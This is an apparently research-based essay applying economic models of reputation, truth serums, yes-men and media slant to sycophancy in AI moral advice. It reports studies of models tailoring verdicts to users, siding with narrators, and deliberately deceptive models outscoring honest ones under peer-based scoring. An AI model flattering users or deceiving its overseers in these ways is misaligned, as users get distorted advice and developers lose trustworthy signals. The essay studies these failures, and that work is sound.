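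For the mother, a verdict of "at fault" works like the good review because it may prompt her to talk to her child and learn more, while "not at fault" gives her no reason to raise the subject. If she thinks there is less than a 50% chance that she was at fault, the system has an incentive to clear her, even when its evidence makes it more likely that she was. Cheng and Reshidi's users had to decide to check a surprising answer, but the mother may get feedback simply by following the advice.

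The advisor leans toward whichever verdict ends the matter, which may not be the one the user prefers. If someone asks whether a friend's insult was unforgivable and is advised to end the friendship, they may never learn that the friend was ready to apologise.

A good reputation can make this worse. Suppose people will see a film if they think there is at least a 25% chance that it is good, and they start at 40%. A critic they expect to be right 80% of the time can lower that to 14% with a bad review, so nobody goes. A critic they expect to be right 65% of the time can lower it only to 26%. People still go and find out whether the film is good, so she has to be honest. Camara and Dupuis call this the "guru effect". A chatbot that people trust enough to act on without further thought would be in the first critic's position.

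A developer can reduce this incentive by collecting the later information whatever the advice was. For instance, every rater, including those the system had cleared of blame, could read the other party's account before giving a final rating.

### Scoring people's answers against one another

Economists have also looked for ways to reward honest reports without ever learning the correct answer. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which uses each person's report to predict someone else's.

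Suppose a large group of raters reads the mother's story. They all know that either 60% or 20% of people privately think she was at fault, and that the two shares are equally likely. A rater who thinks the mother was at fault takes her own opinion as evidence for the higher share, and by Bayes' rule expects 50% of the others to agree with her. A rater who thinks the mother was blameless expects only 33% of the others to say "at fault".

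When a rater reports "at fault", the organiser treats this as a forecast that another rater has a 50% chance of also saying "at fault". When she reports "not at fault", the organiser treats it as a forecast that this chance is 33%. The organiser then pays her according to how accurate the forecast turns out to be, using a rule that pays most, on average, when the forecast matches what she believes. As long as the other raters are honest, she earns most on average by reporting her real opinion, because only that report produces the forecast she believes.

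The organiser has to know the raters' shared expectations to do this. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes that requirement by asking each respondent for both an answer and a prediction of how many others will give it. The score for an answer is

ln(share who gave the answer / share that respondents predicted),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. Respondents also earn a separate score for predicting accurately.

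If 40% of respondents say that the mother was at fault and everyone had predicted 25%, that answer scores ln(0.40/0.25) = ln 1.6, or about 0.47. The other answer, given by 60% when everyone had predicted 75%, scores ln(0.60/0.75) = ln 0.8, or about −0.22. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than predicted, although it would have lost a majority vote.

This can reward honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do. In the example with shares of 60% and 20%, a rater who thinks the mother was at fault would earn about 0.11 on average for saying so and lose about 0.19 for saying the opposite. These are new calculations for a very large group. The rater has no reason to give an answer just because she expects most people to give it, since an answer's popularity doesn't help if everyone expected it.

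*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested this by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise those, although the formula contained no information about which items were real. Paying people according to their scores also made them more truthful.

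Prelec's guarantee holds only if the group is large, its members start with the same expectations about how opinions are distributed, and each person's opinion is evidence about other people's. The others must also be honest. If everyone reported the opposite of what they thought, and predicted others' answers accordingly, they would earn just as much.

The score's most serious limitation for moral verdicts is that it rewards people for reporting what they think, whether or not it is true. Suppose 70% of raters hold a mistaken view and everyone had predicted that 65% would. The mistaken answer earns ln(0.70/0.65), or about 0.07, and the correct one earns ln(0.30/0.35), or about −0.15. If all the raters hold the mistaken view and expect everyone else to hold it, they all earn zero, and the score gives them no reason to reconsider.

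### Can language models check one another?

An AI system can generate its own group of respondents. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy sampled 64 of one model's replies to the same true-or-false question, which came with a user's opinion. Each reply contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". They trained the model on the truth serum's scores, without using any correct answers.

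Before training with the truth serum, the small model SmolLM3-3B changed its answer on 23% of test questions when a user stated an opinion. Afterwards it did so on 4%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on correct answers reduced the changes by about as much, and the best method of doing this used roughly an eightieth of the computing. The truth serum had little effect on this test for three of the four other models tested.

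The method may not have worked for the reason the theory gives. A version that scored only the predictions and ignored the model's answers reduced sycophancy nearly as much. Scoring only the answers made the model give the same answer to almost everything.

Mytsyk and colleagues point out that their reward would also preserve a model's mistaken beliefs. For moral verdicts, it could reduce tailoring but leave a common slant in place. If the model has learned its raters' view that parents deserve the benefit of the doubt, most of the 64 replies will reflect that view.

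Using several different models seems more promising. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score one model's answer by how much it helps a third model predict another's:

score = log P(other's answer | this answer) − log P(other's answer).

A vague or false answer should be little help in predicting what a well-informed model will write. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to deceive, then trained it again using scores for how much an answer helps with such predictions. The deceptive model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the model making the predictions was about 60 times smaller.

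The scores tracked accuracy in some subjects but not in others. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' starting assumptions differ more outside science, which weakens the guarantee. Moral verdicts probably resemble the humanities more than mathematics in this respect.

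The method can also fail when dishonest answers are common. In one test with four models, honest answers scored higher when one model was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. A much weaker predictor did better in some of these cases. The deceptive models had been told to mislead, but a shared moral prejudice could have a similar effect without any intent to deceive, because one prejudiced answer helps predict another.

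Models from different companies share more mistakes than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten AI judges were wrong about the same items and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would count as fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was higher still among the most accurate models.

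Agreement between models can be excellent evidence when the models make different errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement to choose among 12 candidate solutions for each reasoning problem. On one set of competition mathematics problems, this method did as well as a selector given the correct answers. There are many ways to get a calculation wrong, so models that make different mistakes rarely arrive at the same wrong number. But a moral verdict often has only two possible answers, and models that learned from similar raters are likely to share a slant and so err in the same direction.

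### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *I Don't Know* (2020), Matthew Backus and Andrew Little ask why experts so rarely admit that nobody could know the answer to a question, though that is sometimes the honest reply. In their model, some questions are unanswerable, meaning that no expert could know the answer at the time, even if everyone learns it later. Competent experts know the answer to every answerable question and recognise the unanswerable ones, while incompetent experts can do neither.

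Invented numbers make their argument easier to follow. Half of the experts are competent, half of the questions are answerable, and each question has two equally likely answers. The audience checks facts, so it always learns which answer was right, but not whether anyone could have known it.

If experts always admitted ignorance, every incompetent expert would say "I don't know", and competent ones would say it half of the time. Saying it would therefore leave an expert with a reputation of one third. Only competent experts would give answers, so a correct answer would earn a reputation of 1. A guess has an even chance of being correct, so it would earn 0.5 on average. Incompetent experts will guess, and so will competent ones who face an unanswerable question, because admitting ignorance would make them look incompetent.

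Fact-checking alone therefore doesn't produce honest admissions of ignorance. Backus and Little's solution is to check whether the question was answerable. An expert then reveals that she is incompetent if she confidently answers an unanswerable question or says "I don't know" to an answerable one. Competent experts do best by being honest about both kinds of question.

In the example, incompetent experts would then admit ignorance half the time, since they can't tell which kind of question they face. If the audience also checked the answer, these experts would always admit ignorance, because a guess could fail in two ways.

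This is useful for moral questions because it can be easier to check whether a story contains enough information than whether a verdict is right. A developer could write a version of the mother's story in which the verdict depends on whether she had promised to cook, and then delete that detail. A good judge should say that the verdict depends on whether the mother had promised, or ask if she had. The developer knows that the shortened story doesn't contain enough information for a verdict because she deleted the necessary detail herself.

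The test also needs the complete stories, because otherwise a system could score perfectly by never committing to a verdict. Testing each system on both versions would penalise it for clearing the mother when the story omits the promise and for failing to fault her when the story includes it.

A moral question may also have no correct verdict. Perhaps the reasons on each side of a dilemma are evenly balanced, or can't be compared at all. In that case a confident verdict for either side is a mistake, and a competent judge should say that the question has no answer. But checking whether a dilemma has an answer may be as hard as answering it. Disagreement isn't a reliable sign that a question has no answer, because one side may be wrong. In 1800, an evaluator who marked every disputed question as unanswerable would have rewarded a moral judge for saying "I don't know" about slavery.

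If the standard is what the person asking would endorse after reflection, an evaluator can gather some evidence. She could give many people the same dilemma with all the facts and vary which side they hear first. If their settled opinions depend on the order, reflection alone doesn't lead them to one answer, and a system that confidently gives them one is overconfident. If they reach the same opinion in either order, the question probably has an answer by this standard, and the evaluator shouldn't credit a system with modesty for declining to give it.

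## Does it help to hide the audience's opinion or to change who the raters are?

A developer who can't check a moral verdict can still control how much the system knows about its raters and whose ratings count. An advisor that can't guess its audience's opinion can't conform to it. An advisor also gains little by siding with half of its audience if it loses the approval of the other half.

### The worker who guesses what the manager thinks

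Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that judge a worker's findings by a supervisor's opinion. Suppose a manager wants to know how many customers left because of a price rise, a number that nobody will ever observe. He has a rough estimate and wants a worker to investigate more carefully. To motivate her, he offers a bonus that shrinks with the square of the gap between her figure and his.

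The bonus works well if she has no idea what he thinks. Both are estimating the same number, and he is as likely to guess too high as too low, so she does best by getting as close to the truth as she can. If her investigation points to 200 customers, her best prediction of his estimate is also 200, so she reports 200.

If she hears something about his estimate, she can use that to predict it better. In a simplified version of the model, her best report is

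report = (1 − w) × her own estimate + w × what she has heard about his, with w = V / (V + σ²).

Here V is the variance of his estimate around her prediction of it, and σ² is the variance of the error in what she has heard. Suppose a colleague tells her that the manager's estimate is about 100. If this rumour is as uncertain as her own prediction, w is one half and she reports 150. If the manager told her himself, w is 1 and she reports 100. Hiding his estimate from her makes σ² large, which brings her report back to 200.

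The rumour also weakens her reason to work. Her gain from a small improvement in her own estimate is multiplied by (1 − w)², so it falls to a quarter when w is one half and to nothing when w is 1. The manager can't fully correct for the rumour, because he knows his own estimate but not exactly what she heard. He could subtract his estimate's influence from her report, but the rumour's error would remain.

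Prendergast shows that a firm may therefore do better without incentive pay. If the worker's pay doesn't depend on her report, she has no reason to lie, but also no reason to do more than the minimum. In the simplified version, a smaller bonus wouldn't make her more honest, because a worker who cares only about money would give the same report for a bonus of £1 as for one of £1,000. Similarly, a developer who stopped using ratings of moral answers would stop rewarding agreement, but would also stop rewarding the system for noticing facts that matter to the verdict.

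Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. In the simplified example, the manager might achieve this by asking the worker for both her own estimate and what she has heard about his, then paying her according to how well the two together predict his figure. She would gain nothing by misstating either one, and a larger bonus could make up for the weaker reward for effort. But if she already knew his estimate exactly, her own work would add nothing to the prediction, so no bonus would give her a reason to do it. A chatbot is often in that position because users tell it what they think.

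The blog post *Why Yes Men* on Overcoming Bias points out that the manager should therefore hide his opinion as long as possible. It adds that most real managers with yes men do the opposite. One explanation it offers is that these managers' own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

### What hiding the user's view leaves behind

Hiding the manager's opinion works completely only if the worker can't predict his errors. Suppose she knows that managers generally underestimate the damage from price rises by 50 customers. She will then report 150 without knowing this manager's opinion. Hiding his estimate keeps her from copying his personal errors, but not the errors he shares with other managers. Similarly, hiding a user's view from an AI moral judge can stop it from tailoring its answers to that user, but it will still lean toward the biases that users share.

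The simplest way to hide a user's stated opinion is to delete it before the system reads the prompt. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the prior stands for what the user has conveyed to the AI, so a system that never sees her opinion has to guess what people in general believe. But a first-person story still shows which side the user is on, so if users rate the replies, training will still favour replies that side with the narrator. Deleting opinions can also remove facts that should affect the verdict, such as the fact that the mother left dinner in the fridge.

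The developer could also have strangers rate the replies without telling them who asked. Strangers have no stake in the quarrel, but if most of them side with parents, the system will learn to side with parents too, whoever wrote the prompt.

Another option is to turn the two-sided test into a scoring rule. The system would earn a point for reaching the same verdict on the mother whether she or her child describes their quarrel. The developer wouldn't need to know the correct verdict. Since both or neither may be at fault, the developer could ask about each person separately after each version. However, a system that always sided with the parent would get full marks.

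An example shows what happens when any of these measures removes all of the tailoring. Suppose the evidence supports 50 on the earlier scale from 0 (for the teenager) to 100 (for the mother), the common slant toward parents adds 15 points, and tailoring moves the verdict 10 points toward whoever asks.

| | Mother asks | Teenager asks |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with tailoring | 75 | 55 |
| Verdict without tailoring | 65 | 65 |
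| Verdict the evidence supports | 50 | 50 |

The mother's verdict improves from 25 points off to 15. But the teenager's gets worse, from 5 points off to 15, because tailoring had been cancelling most of the common slant. The average error stays at 15 points, although the system now scores perfectly for consistency. A reform that looks even-handed can therefore hurt people whose side the raters tend to disfavour.

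### Scoring the reasoning without the verdict

A developer could hide the system's verdict from the rater instead of hiding the user's opinion from the system. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows why an audience can do better when it doesn't see what an agent did, even if it always learns whether the agent was right.

His example works for a moral judge deciding whether an accused person did wrong. A skilled judge always recognises wrongdoing but can only guess when the person is innocent. An unskilled judge guesses every time. The accused is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. The judge is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and she doesn't know which she is.

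Suppose the audience expects her to follow her evidence and sees both her verdict and the truth. Her reputation is the chance the audience gives to her being skilled. If she says "guilty", it rises to 2/3 when she is right and stays at 1/2 when she is wrong. If she says "innocent", it stays at 1/2 when she is right and falls to zero when she is wrong. Even when her evidence points to innocence, she can expect a reputation of 0.56 from saying "guilty" and only 0.33 from saying "innocent", so she says "guilty" whatever her evidence and is right only half the time.

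If the audience learns only whether she was right, her reputation is 3/5 when she was and 1/3 when she wasn't. (The paper gives 2/5 for the second figure, but Bayes' rule yields 1/3, and the conclusion is the same.) She then does best by following her evidence, and is right 5/8 of the time.

The judge gives the verdict her audience expects from a skilled judge. Prat calls this conformist, although the audience began with no view about guilt for her to lean toward. The problem arises only when one verdict suggests much more skill than the other. If skilled judges also recognised innocence at least 75% of the time, a judge could be honest even when the audience sees her verdict, and seeing it would help the audience identify skilled judges.

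Prat cites possible real-world evidence from a finding that US pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Pension fund clients discuss strategy with their managers, while mutual fund investors typically look only at yearly returns. The two kinds of fund differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The remedy is hard to apply to moral advice because raters see the verdict at once and may never learn whether it was right. In Prat's model, the less likely an audience is to see an action's consequences, the stronger the case for hiding the action from it. But if raters see neither the verdict nor its consequences, they can rate only the reasoning.

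The students and scientists in the earlier experiments rated research more highly when its results suited them, so they evidently don't judge reasoning separately from its conclusion very well when they can see the conclusion. Hiding the conclusion should help, since raters could no longer treat an unwelcome result as a sign of poor work. But raters can usually guess the conclusion from moral reasoning, as when they read that the child had been waiting for dinner since six.

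People also agree only moderately on which arguments are good. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), correlations between three experts' ratings of argument quality ranged from about 0.43 to 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An AI judge agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with one another. On another dataset, a smaller AI judge that gave a consistent preference chose the argument people preferred 93% of the time when their preference was strong, but only 55% of the time when it was weak. None of these tests hid the arguments' conclusions, so they don't show whether the people or the AI judges could ignore those conclusions.

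De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then trained a small version of Google's Gemma model to argue well. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, each a conflict between two duties that could not both be fulfilled. The model wrote eight arguments per prompt and compared them in pairs for quality. These comparisons determined its reward, and no verdict was marked as correct in advance.

After training, reversing the order of the two options in ambiguous dilemmas changed the model's verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. The model still sided with the narrator in both versions of a quarrel almost as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%). It accepted the user's framing slightly more often, and its accuracy in identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

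The training mainly changed how the model sounded. It used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching firm verdicts uses the easiest premises available, those in the user's story. They trained only one small model, and it was its own judge, so human raters might have rewarded something better. But the result is what we would expect from Prat's model, because a system can shape its visible reasoning, too, to look skilled.

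Given four worked examples, the untrained model sided with both narrators less often, at 26.8%, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts, up from about 5%. Wang and Koch likewise note that training a model out of one form of sycophancy doesn't stop it from showing others. A developer who scores a system only on swapped stories could easily miss the other forms.

### One advisor for two opposed groups

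Common slant exists because raters lean the same way, so a developer could try to recruit raters who lean different ways. Gentzkow and Shapiro consider a newspaper with two equally large groups of readers, one leaning toward R and the other equally strongly toward L. In the earlier example, where readers are 70% sure, an honest newspaper's report gives it a reputation of 0.530 with the group that agrees with the report and 0.441 with the other group. Its average reputation is the same whichever side the report supports.

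The newspaper has no reputation to gain from leaning either way, so it prefers to be honest if there is any chance that readers will learn the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro also show that the newspaper can't be dishonest in equilibrium. If readers expected it to print R after some l signals, both groups would trust its R reports less and its L reports more, so it would do better to print L.

This depends on the newspaper printing the same report for everybody. A chatbot replies to each user separately, so if it can tell which group a user belongs to, it can please both groups. A mixed pool of raters therefore removes common slant only if the developer also hides the user's side from the chatbot.

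The groups don't have to be exactly equal for the mixture to help. The figures that follow are new calculations from Gentzkow and Shapiro's formulas, for a newspaper that starts with an open mind. Suppose 70% of readers lean toward R, 30% lean equally strongly toward L, and the newspaper has an l signal. If no feedback comes, printing R gains it 0.089 with each reader in the larger group and loses it 0.089 with each reader in the smaller one. The average gain per reader is

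0.7 × 0.089 − 0.3 × 0.089 ≈ 0.036.

If feedback does come, misreporting still loses the newspaper 0.333 on average, because both groups punish an error equally. The chance of feedback needed for honesty is therefore

0.036 / (0.036 + 0.333) ≈ 0.10,

compared with about 0.21 when all readers lean toward R. With a 90:10 split it is about 0.18, and with a 60:40 split about 0.05. The mixture also helps when feedback is almost impossible. At 70:30, the newspaper would suppress about 7.5% of its contrary signals instead of 21%.

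Counting heads isn't enough, though, because people who are surer of their views react more strongly to a report. If the 30% were 90% sure of L and the 70% were still only 70% sure of R, the newspaper would gain by leaning toward the minority. (Readers that confident fall outside Gentzkow and Shapiro's assumptions, but the reputation formula still applies.)

The balance also has to hold on each question. A pool of raters might split 90:10 in favour of parents on half of all family quarrels and 90:10 in favour of teenagers on the other half. That pool is balanced on average, but on each quarrel the system gains almost as much by leaning toward the majority as it would with a one-sided audience. Recruiting equal numbers of conservatives and liberals may not produce an even split over a missed dinner. The developer could instead ask raters for their own verdict on each story before they see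 any replies, then give the two sides equal total weight.

Even a perfectly balanced audience only removes the incentive to lean. Without feedback, the newspaper does equally well whether it reports honestly or misreports. Similarly, an AI system whose raters' opinions cancel out gets no reward for changing its verdicts in either direction, so it keeps whatever lean it had before that stage of training.

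That lean may already be large before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Once the models had learned to follow instructions, they already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one of the larger later increases, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by about 12 points after training on problems with verifiable answers, which involved no raters.

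These were small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the averages for social advice measured things like emotional validation, not which party a model blamed. Raters' preferences may also have entered earlier, if the instruction-following examples included answers from systems trained on approval. Still, the results suggest that to remove all of a system's lean, developers would need to change the examples it learned from as well as who compares its finished answers.

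### Errors that all the raters share

Balancing works by setting one group's opinions against another's, so it can't touch a mistake that both groups make. Suppose a developer fits a separate reward model to each of two groups and takes a weighted average of their scores. The score advantage of a reply that clears the mother is then

q + e + (2s − 1) × d.

Here q is the credit both groups give the reply for its real merits, d is how far each group's own opinion shifts its rating, s is the weight on the group that favours the mother, and e is an error all the raters share. Setting s to one half cancels d, but no choice of s changes e.

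Recruiting different people sometimes turns a shared error into one that balancing can remove. If every rater is a parent, a bias toward parents is part of their shared error. Adding teenagers turns that bias into a disagreement that the developer can remove by balancing the two groups. But this requires finding people who don't share the error. A developer in 1800 could have balanced raters by region, trade and religion and still have found few who thought that animals or children had rights.

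Raters can also share an error because of their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing conditions may change what raters prefer. A rater who has spent hours labelling disturbing material might come to favour replies that offer immediate emotional comfort. If colleagues work under the same conditions, their preferences may shift in the same direction, and collecting more ratings won't average the shift away. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis but haven't measured the effect. Most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from moderating harmful content, though the same workers may also compare chatbot answers.

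Developers often check the quality of ratings by measuring how often raters agree, but agreement can't reveal a shift that all the raters share. Suppose rested raters choose the more comforting of two replies half the time, and exhausted raters choose it 65% of the time. Two rested raters will agree on 50% of comparisons and two exhausted raters on 0.65² + 0.35², or about 54.5%, so exhaustion would make the data look slightly more reliable while biasing it.

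Checking whether raters agree with each other can even create shared errors. A rater who keeps her job by matching her colleagues has the same incentive as the worker whose bonus depends on matching the manager. She does best to choose the answer she expects her colleagues to choose, even if she thinks the other one is better.

A more useful check would be to give the same pairs of replies to raters at the start and end of a shift, or to people who have and haven't been working on distressing material. Outside researchers can rarely do this with existing data, because public datasets don't usually record what raters had been doing beforehand. A developer could run the comparison, but it would miss errors that raters make regardless of working conditions.

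## Do competition and side-by-side comparison make advisors honest?

Misreporting is riskier for an advisor with a rival, because the rival may expose it. Gentzkow and Shapiro add competitors to their model of a newspaper and find that these competitors can supply the feedback that readers otherwise lack. Whether competitors do so depends on who owns them and what they know.

### Rivals who expose mistakes

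Suppose one newspaper gets a scoop on whether a tax cut created jobs. Its rivals see its report, learn the true state and then publish reports of their own. Readers can now learn the truth from a rival as well as from events. If events reveal it with probability μ, and a reader sees at least one rival's report with probability ρ, her total chance of feedback is

μ + (1 − μ) × ρ.

In the earlier example, a newspaper that began with an open mind became honest once readers had about a 21% chance of learning the truth. If events reveal the truth only 2% of the time but a quarter of readers see a rival's report, that chance is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25, or 26.5%, which is enough to keep the newspaper honest. With more newspapers, a reader is more likely to see a second report, so slant falls as competitors enter.

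The rivals report honestly because they know the truth and a false report would only put their reputations at risk. But this argument holds only if there is some chance, however small, that events will reveal the truth. Otherwise, a normal newspaper could print R or L at random, in the proportions readers expect, and nobody could tell it from an honest one. Moral verdicts are close to this case, since events can rarely show whether a verdict was right.

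Now suppose one owner runs all the newspapers, and they are either all high-quality or all normal. High-quality newspapers never contradict one another, so a contradiction would prove that the owner's newspapers are normal. The later newspapers therefore repeat the scoop whether or not it was true, and adding newspapers does not reduce slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that the result could change if the newspapers differed in quality.

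Their evidence on competition comes from local television before the 2000 US election. In 58 media markets, they measured how evenly stations divided speaking time between George W. Bush and Al Gore. Each additional station with local news was associated with about a third of a standard deviation less imbalance. The association remained after they controlled for region, population and income. But equal speaking time isn't the same as accuracy, and markets with many stations may differ in other ways.

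There is less evidence about joint ownership. Conversable Economist (2015) also discusses the earlier finding that owners explain little of newspapers' slant. This suggests that owners don't impose their own politics, but it doesn't show whether newspapers with the same owner would correct each other's mistakes.

### A market that splits in two

Readers may also choose newspapers that share their views. Gentzkow and Shapiro consider two newspapers and two groups of readers of the same size. One group leans toward R, and the other leans equally strongly toward L. Each reader reads only one newspaper, so neither newspaper can expose the other.

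In one equilibrium, one newspaper serves the R group and suppresses some l signals, while the other serves the L group and suppresses some r signals. If each group is 70% sure of its view, as in the earlier example, each newspaper suppresses about 21% of contrary signals. A reader in the R group then expects to be right 78% of the time if she follows the newspaper that leans her way, but only 69% if she follows the other one. That is slightly worse than the 70% she expects if she ignores the news and acts on her prior. So she stays with her own side's newspaper, although she would prefer an honest one.

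The same market can also produce honest reporting. Readers from both groups may divide evenly between two honest newspapers, or they may all read one honest newspaper while the other slants its reports and has no readers. In both cases, an evenly mixed audience gives an honest newspaper no reason to slant, as with a single newspaper. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium a market will reach.

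A chatbot that tailors its verdicts produces the split market without a competitor, like two newspapers under one name.

### When readers enjoy being agreed with

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, reach a much less hopeful conclusion about competition. Their readers dislike slant but also dislike news that conflicts with their beliefs. A reader's benefit from a newspaper is

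U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P.

Here ū is the basic value of the news, P is the price and b is what the reader believes. The newspaper has data d and adds a slant s, so the news she reads is n = d + s. The constants χ and φ measure how much she dislikes slant and how much she dislikes contradiction. The report she likes best is a compromise between her belief and the data:

n = (φb + χd) / (φ + χ).

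Suppose all readers expect the tax cut to have created 100,000 jobs, the data show 20,000, and readers dislike departures from the data as much as departures from their expectations. A newspaper with no competitors reports 60,000, and if a second newspaper enters, both report that same number. Competition drives the price down to the cost of production but leaves the slant unchanged, because a newspaper that moved closer to the data would please its readers less.

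When readers disagree, competition can increase slant. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly from a loss of 100,000 jobs to a gain of 100,000, and the data show no change. A single newspaper that wants to keep every reader reports no change. If there are two competing newspapers, one reports a loss of 75,000 and the other a gain of 75,000, though even the most optimistic reader would prefer a report of a 50,000 gain. The newspapers move this far apart so that both can charge more, since readers who find the alternative unattractive are less likely to switch over a small difference in price.

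A single owner of both newspapers wouldn't need to protect them from price competition with each other. Mullainathan and Shleifer point out that this owner would still give the papers different slants, but neither slant would be more extreme than the views of the most extreme readers. Joint ownership therefore moderates the news in their model, whereas in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model it removes a check on errors.

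Someone who reads both newspapers can be much better informed than someone who reads one. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that newspapers slant by leaving out facts. If one leaves out the bad news and the other the good news, a reader of both gets all of it. But if both lean the same way, she learns only what the less slanted newspaper printed. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does.

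### What would decide between the two models?

The two models differ on how much exposure hurts an advisor. Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers want the truth and aren't sure which newspapers are good, so a newspaper loses their trust when a rival exposes its mistake. Mullainathan and Shleifer's readers want some slant and know how each newspaper slants its reports before they buy it, so a rival that exposed the slant would tell them nothing new. If readers in their model didn't want confirmation, newspapers wouldn't slant at all, even without competitors.

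Data on what people read can't easily separate the two explanations, because both predict that people choose like-minded sources. *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024) reports experiments designed to separate them, using real *Boston Herald* articles about official estimates of two policies. One estimate was that a higher minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The newspaper had published one article that gave only the job losses and another that gave both figures. The researchers told each participant about one of these articles, then offered a newsletter of the newspaper's stories.

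Learning that the newspaper had left out the poverty figure cut sign-ups among Biden voters by 8.6 percentage points, from 18.1%, but had almost no effect on Trump voters. In a second experiment, the article left out a figure that favoured a Republican healthcare plan. Sign-ups fell by 5.2 points among Trump voters, from 19.1%, and by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points among Biden voters.

Both groups thought the selective newspaper was less accurate, whichever side it favoured. They turned away from it when it favoured the other side, but were neither drawn to it nor put off when it favoured their own. A desire for accuracy alone would have put them off in both cases, and a desire for confirmation alone would have drawn them to a newspaper on their side. Chopra and colleagues estimate that the two motives were about equally important.

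These experiments measured demand for a newsletter and didn't introduce a competitor. A more direct test would add a news source in randomly chosen towns where most people share the same views, and check whether the existing newspaper began printing more facts that its readers didn't welcome. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts that it would. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model predicts that the newspaper would print the same stories and lower its price. If AI users resemble the voters in the experiments, competition should restrain chatbots that slant against their users' beliefs much more than chatbots that slant toward those beliefs.

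### What counts as an independent AI judge?

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, rivals are independent because each has its own reputation to protect, and they can correct one another because they know the truth. AI judges from different companies have separate reputations, but they may have learned from the same texts, from raters with similar opinions or from the same public reward model. If so, they can make the same mistakes without the companies coordinating. The ten AI judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were equivalent to only about three and a half independent ones.

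Even a fully independent second opinion does less than a rival who knows the truth. Suppose the mother is 70% sure she was blameless and asks two chatbots. She thinks each is equally likely to be well informed, and so always right, or poorly informed and right 80% of the time. She assumes that both are honest and that their errors are unrelated. A new calculation gives the first chatbot's reputation after she has read both replies:

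| | Second chatbot clears her | Second chatbot faults her |
|---|---|---|
| First chatbot clears her | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| First chatbot faults her | 0.17 | 0.54 |

When the chatbots disagree, she can't tell from their replies which one is wrong, so she relies on her prior belief. The chatbot that cleared her keeps more than twice the reputation of the one that faulted her.

The second opinion can still make honesty the better choice. Suppose the first chatbot is poorly informed, began with an open mind and has evidence that she was at fault. Adding a second chatbot lowers the first one's expected reward for clearing her from 0.53 to 0.43, while its reward for faulting her is 0.44 either way, so honesty becomes narrowly better. If it began with her prior instead, it still does better to clear her even with a second chatbot, by 0.45 to 0.39.

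Now suppose the second chatbot always sides with the mother, but she believes it is honest. The first chatbot then earns 0.55 by clearing her and only 0.17 by faulting her. A rival with the same slant is therefore worse than no rival, because its agreement looks like confirmation. If she knew the second chatbot always took her side, she would ignore it.

A company that offered a second model to check its first would be like the owner of several newspapers. If users judged the company as a whole, it would have a reason to make the two models agree. Training them on different raters might make their errors less alike, but the models would still share the company's reputation.

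Competition looks more promising when the slant comes from the companies' own aims. Gentzkow and colleagues consider two newspapers that both want to push readers to the left. Readers who want the truth choose the less slanted one, so each newspaper gains by slanting a little less than the other, until neither slants. But they also describe work by Brocas and others in which a newspaper can make its rival's news uninformative. Removing the slant then takes two newspapers on each side.

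*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI companies whose aims differ from their users'. It finds that someone who consults several differently biased models can do as well as someone with a single model that fully shares her aims. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) says this requires the user's goal to be a weighted sum of the companies' goals, with no negative weights. Suppose one company wants accuracy plus a lean toward parents, and another wants accuracy plus an equal lean toward teenagers. Averaging their goals cancels the leans and leaves accuracy. If both lean toward parents, every such sum does too, so adding companies helps only if some of them lean the other way.

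The second paper also extends the result to users with different goals, and finds that companies can serve every user well if they personalise their models, even when no company shares any user's goals. So changing an answer to suit the user is not always harmful. But the proof concerns companies with their own aims, and if a user's goal is to hear that she was right, a sycophantic answer serves that goal.

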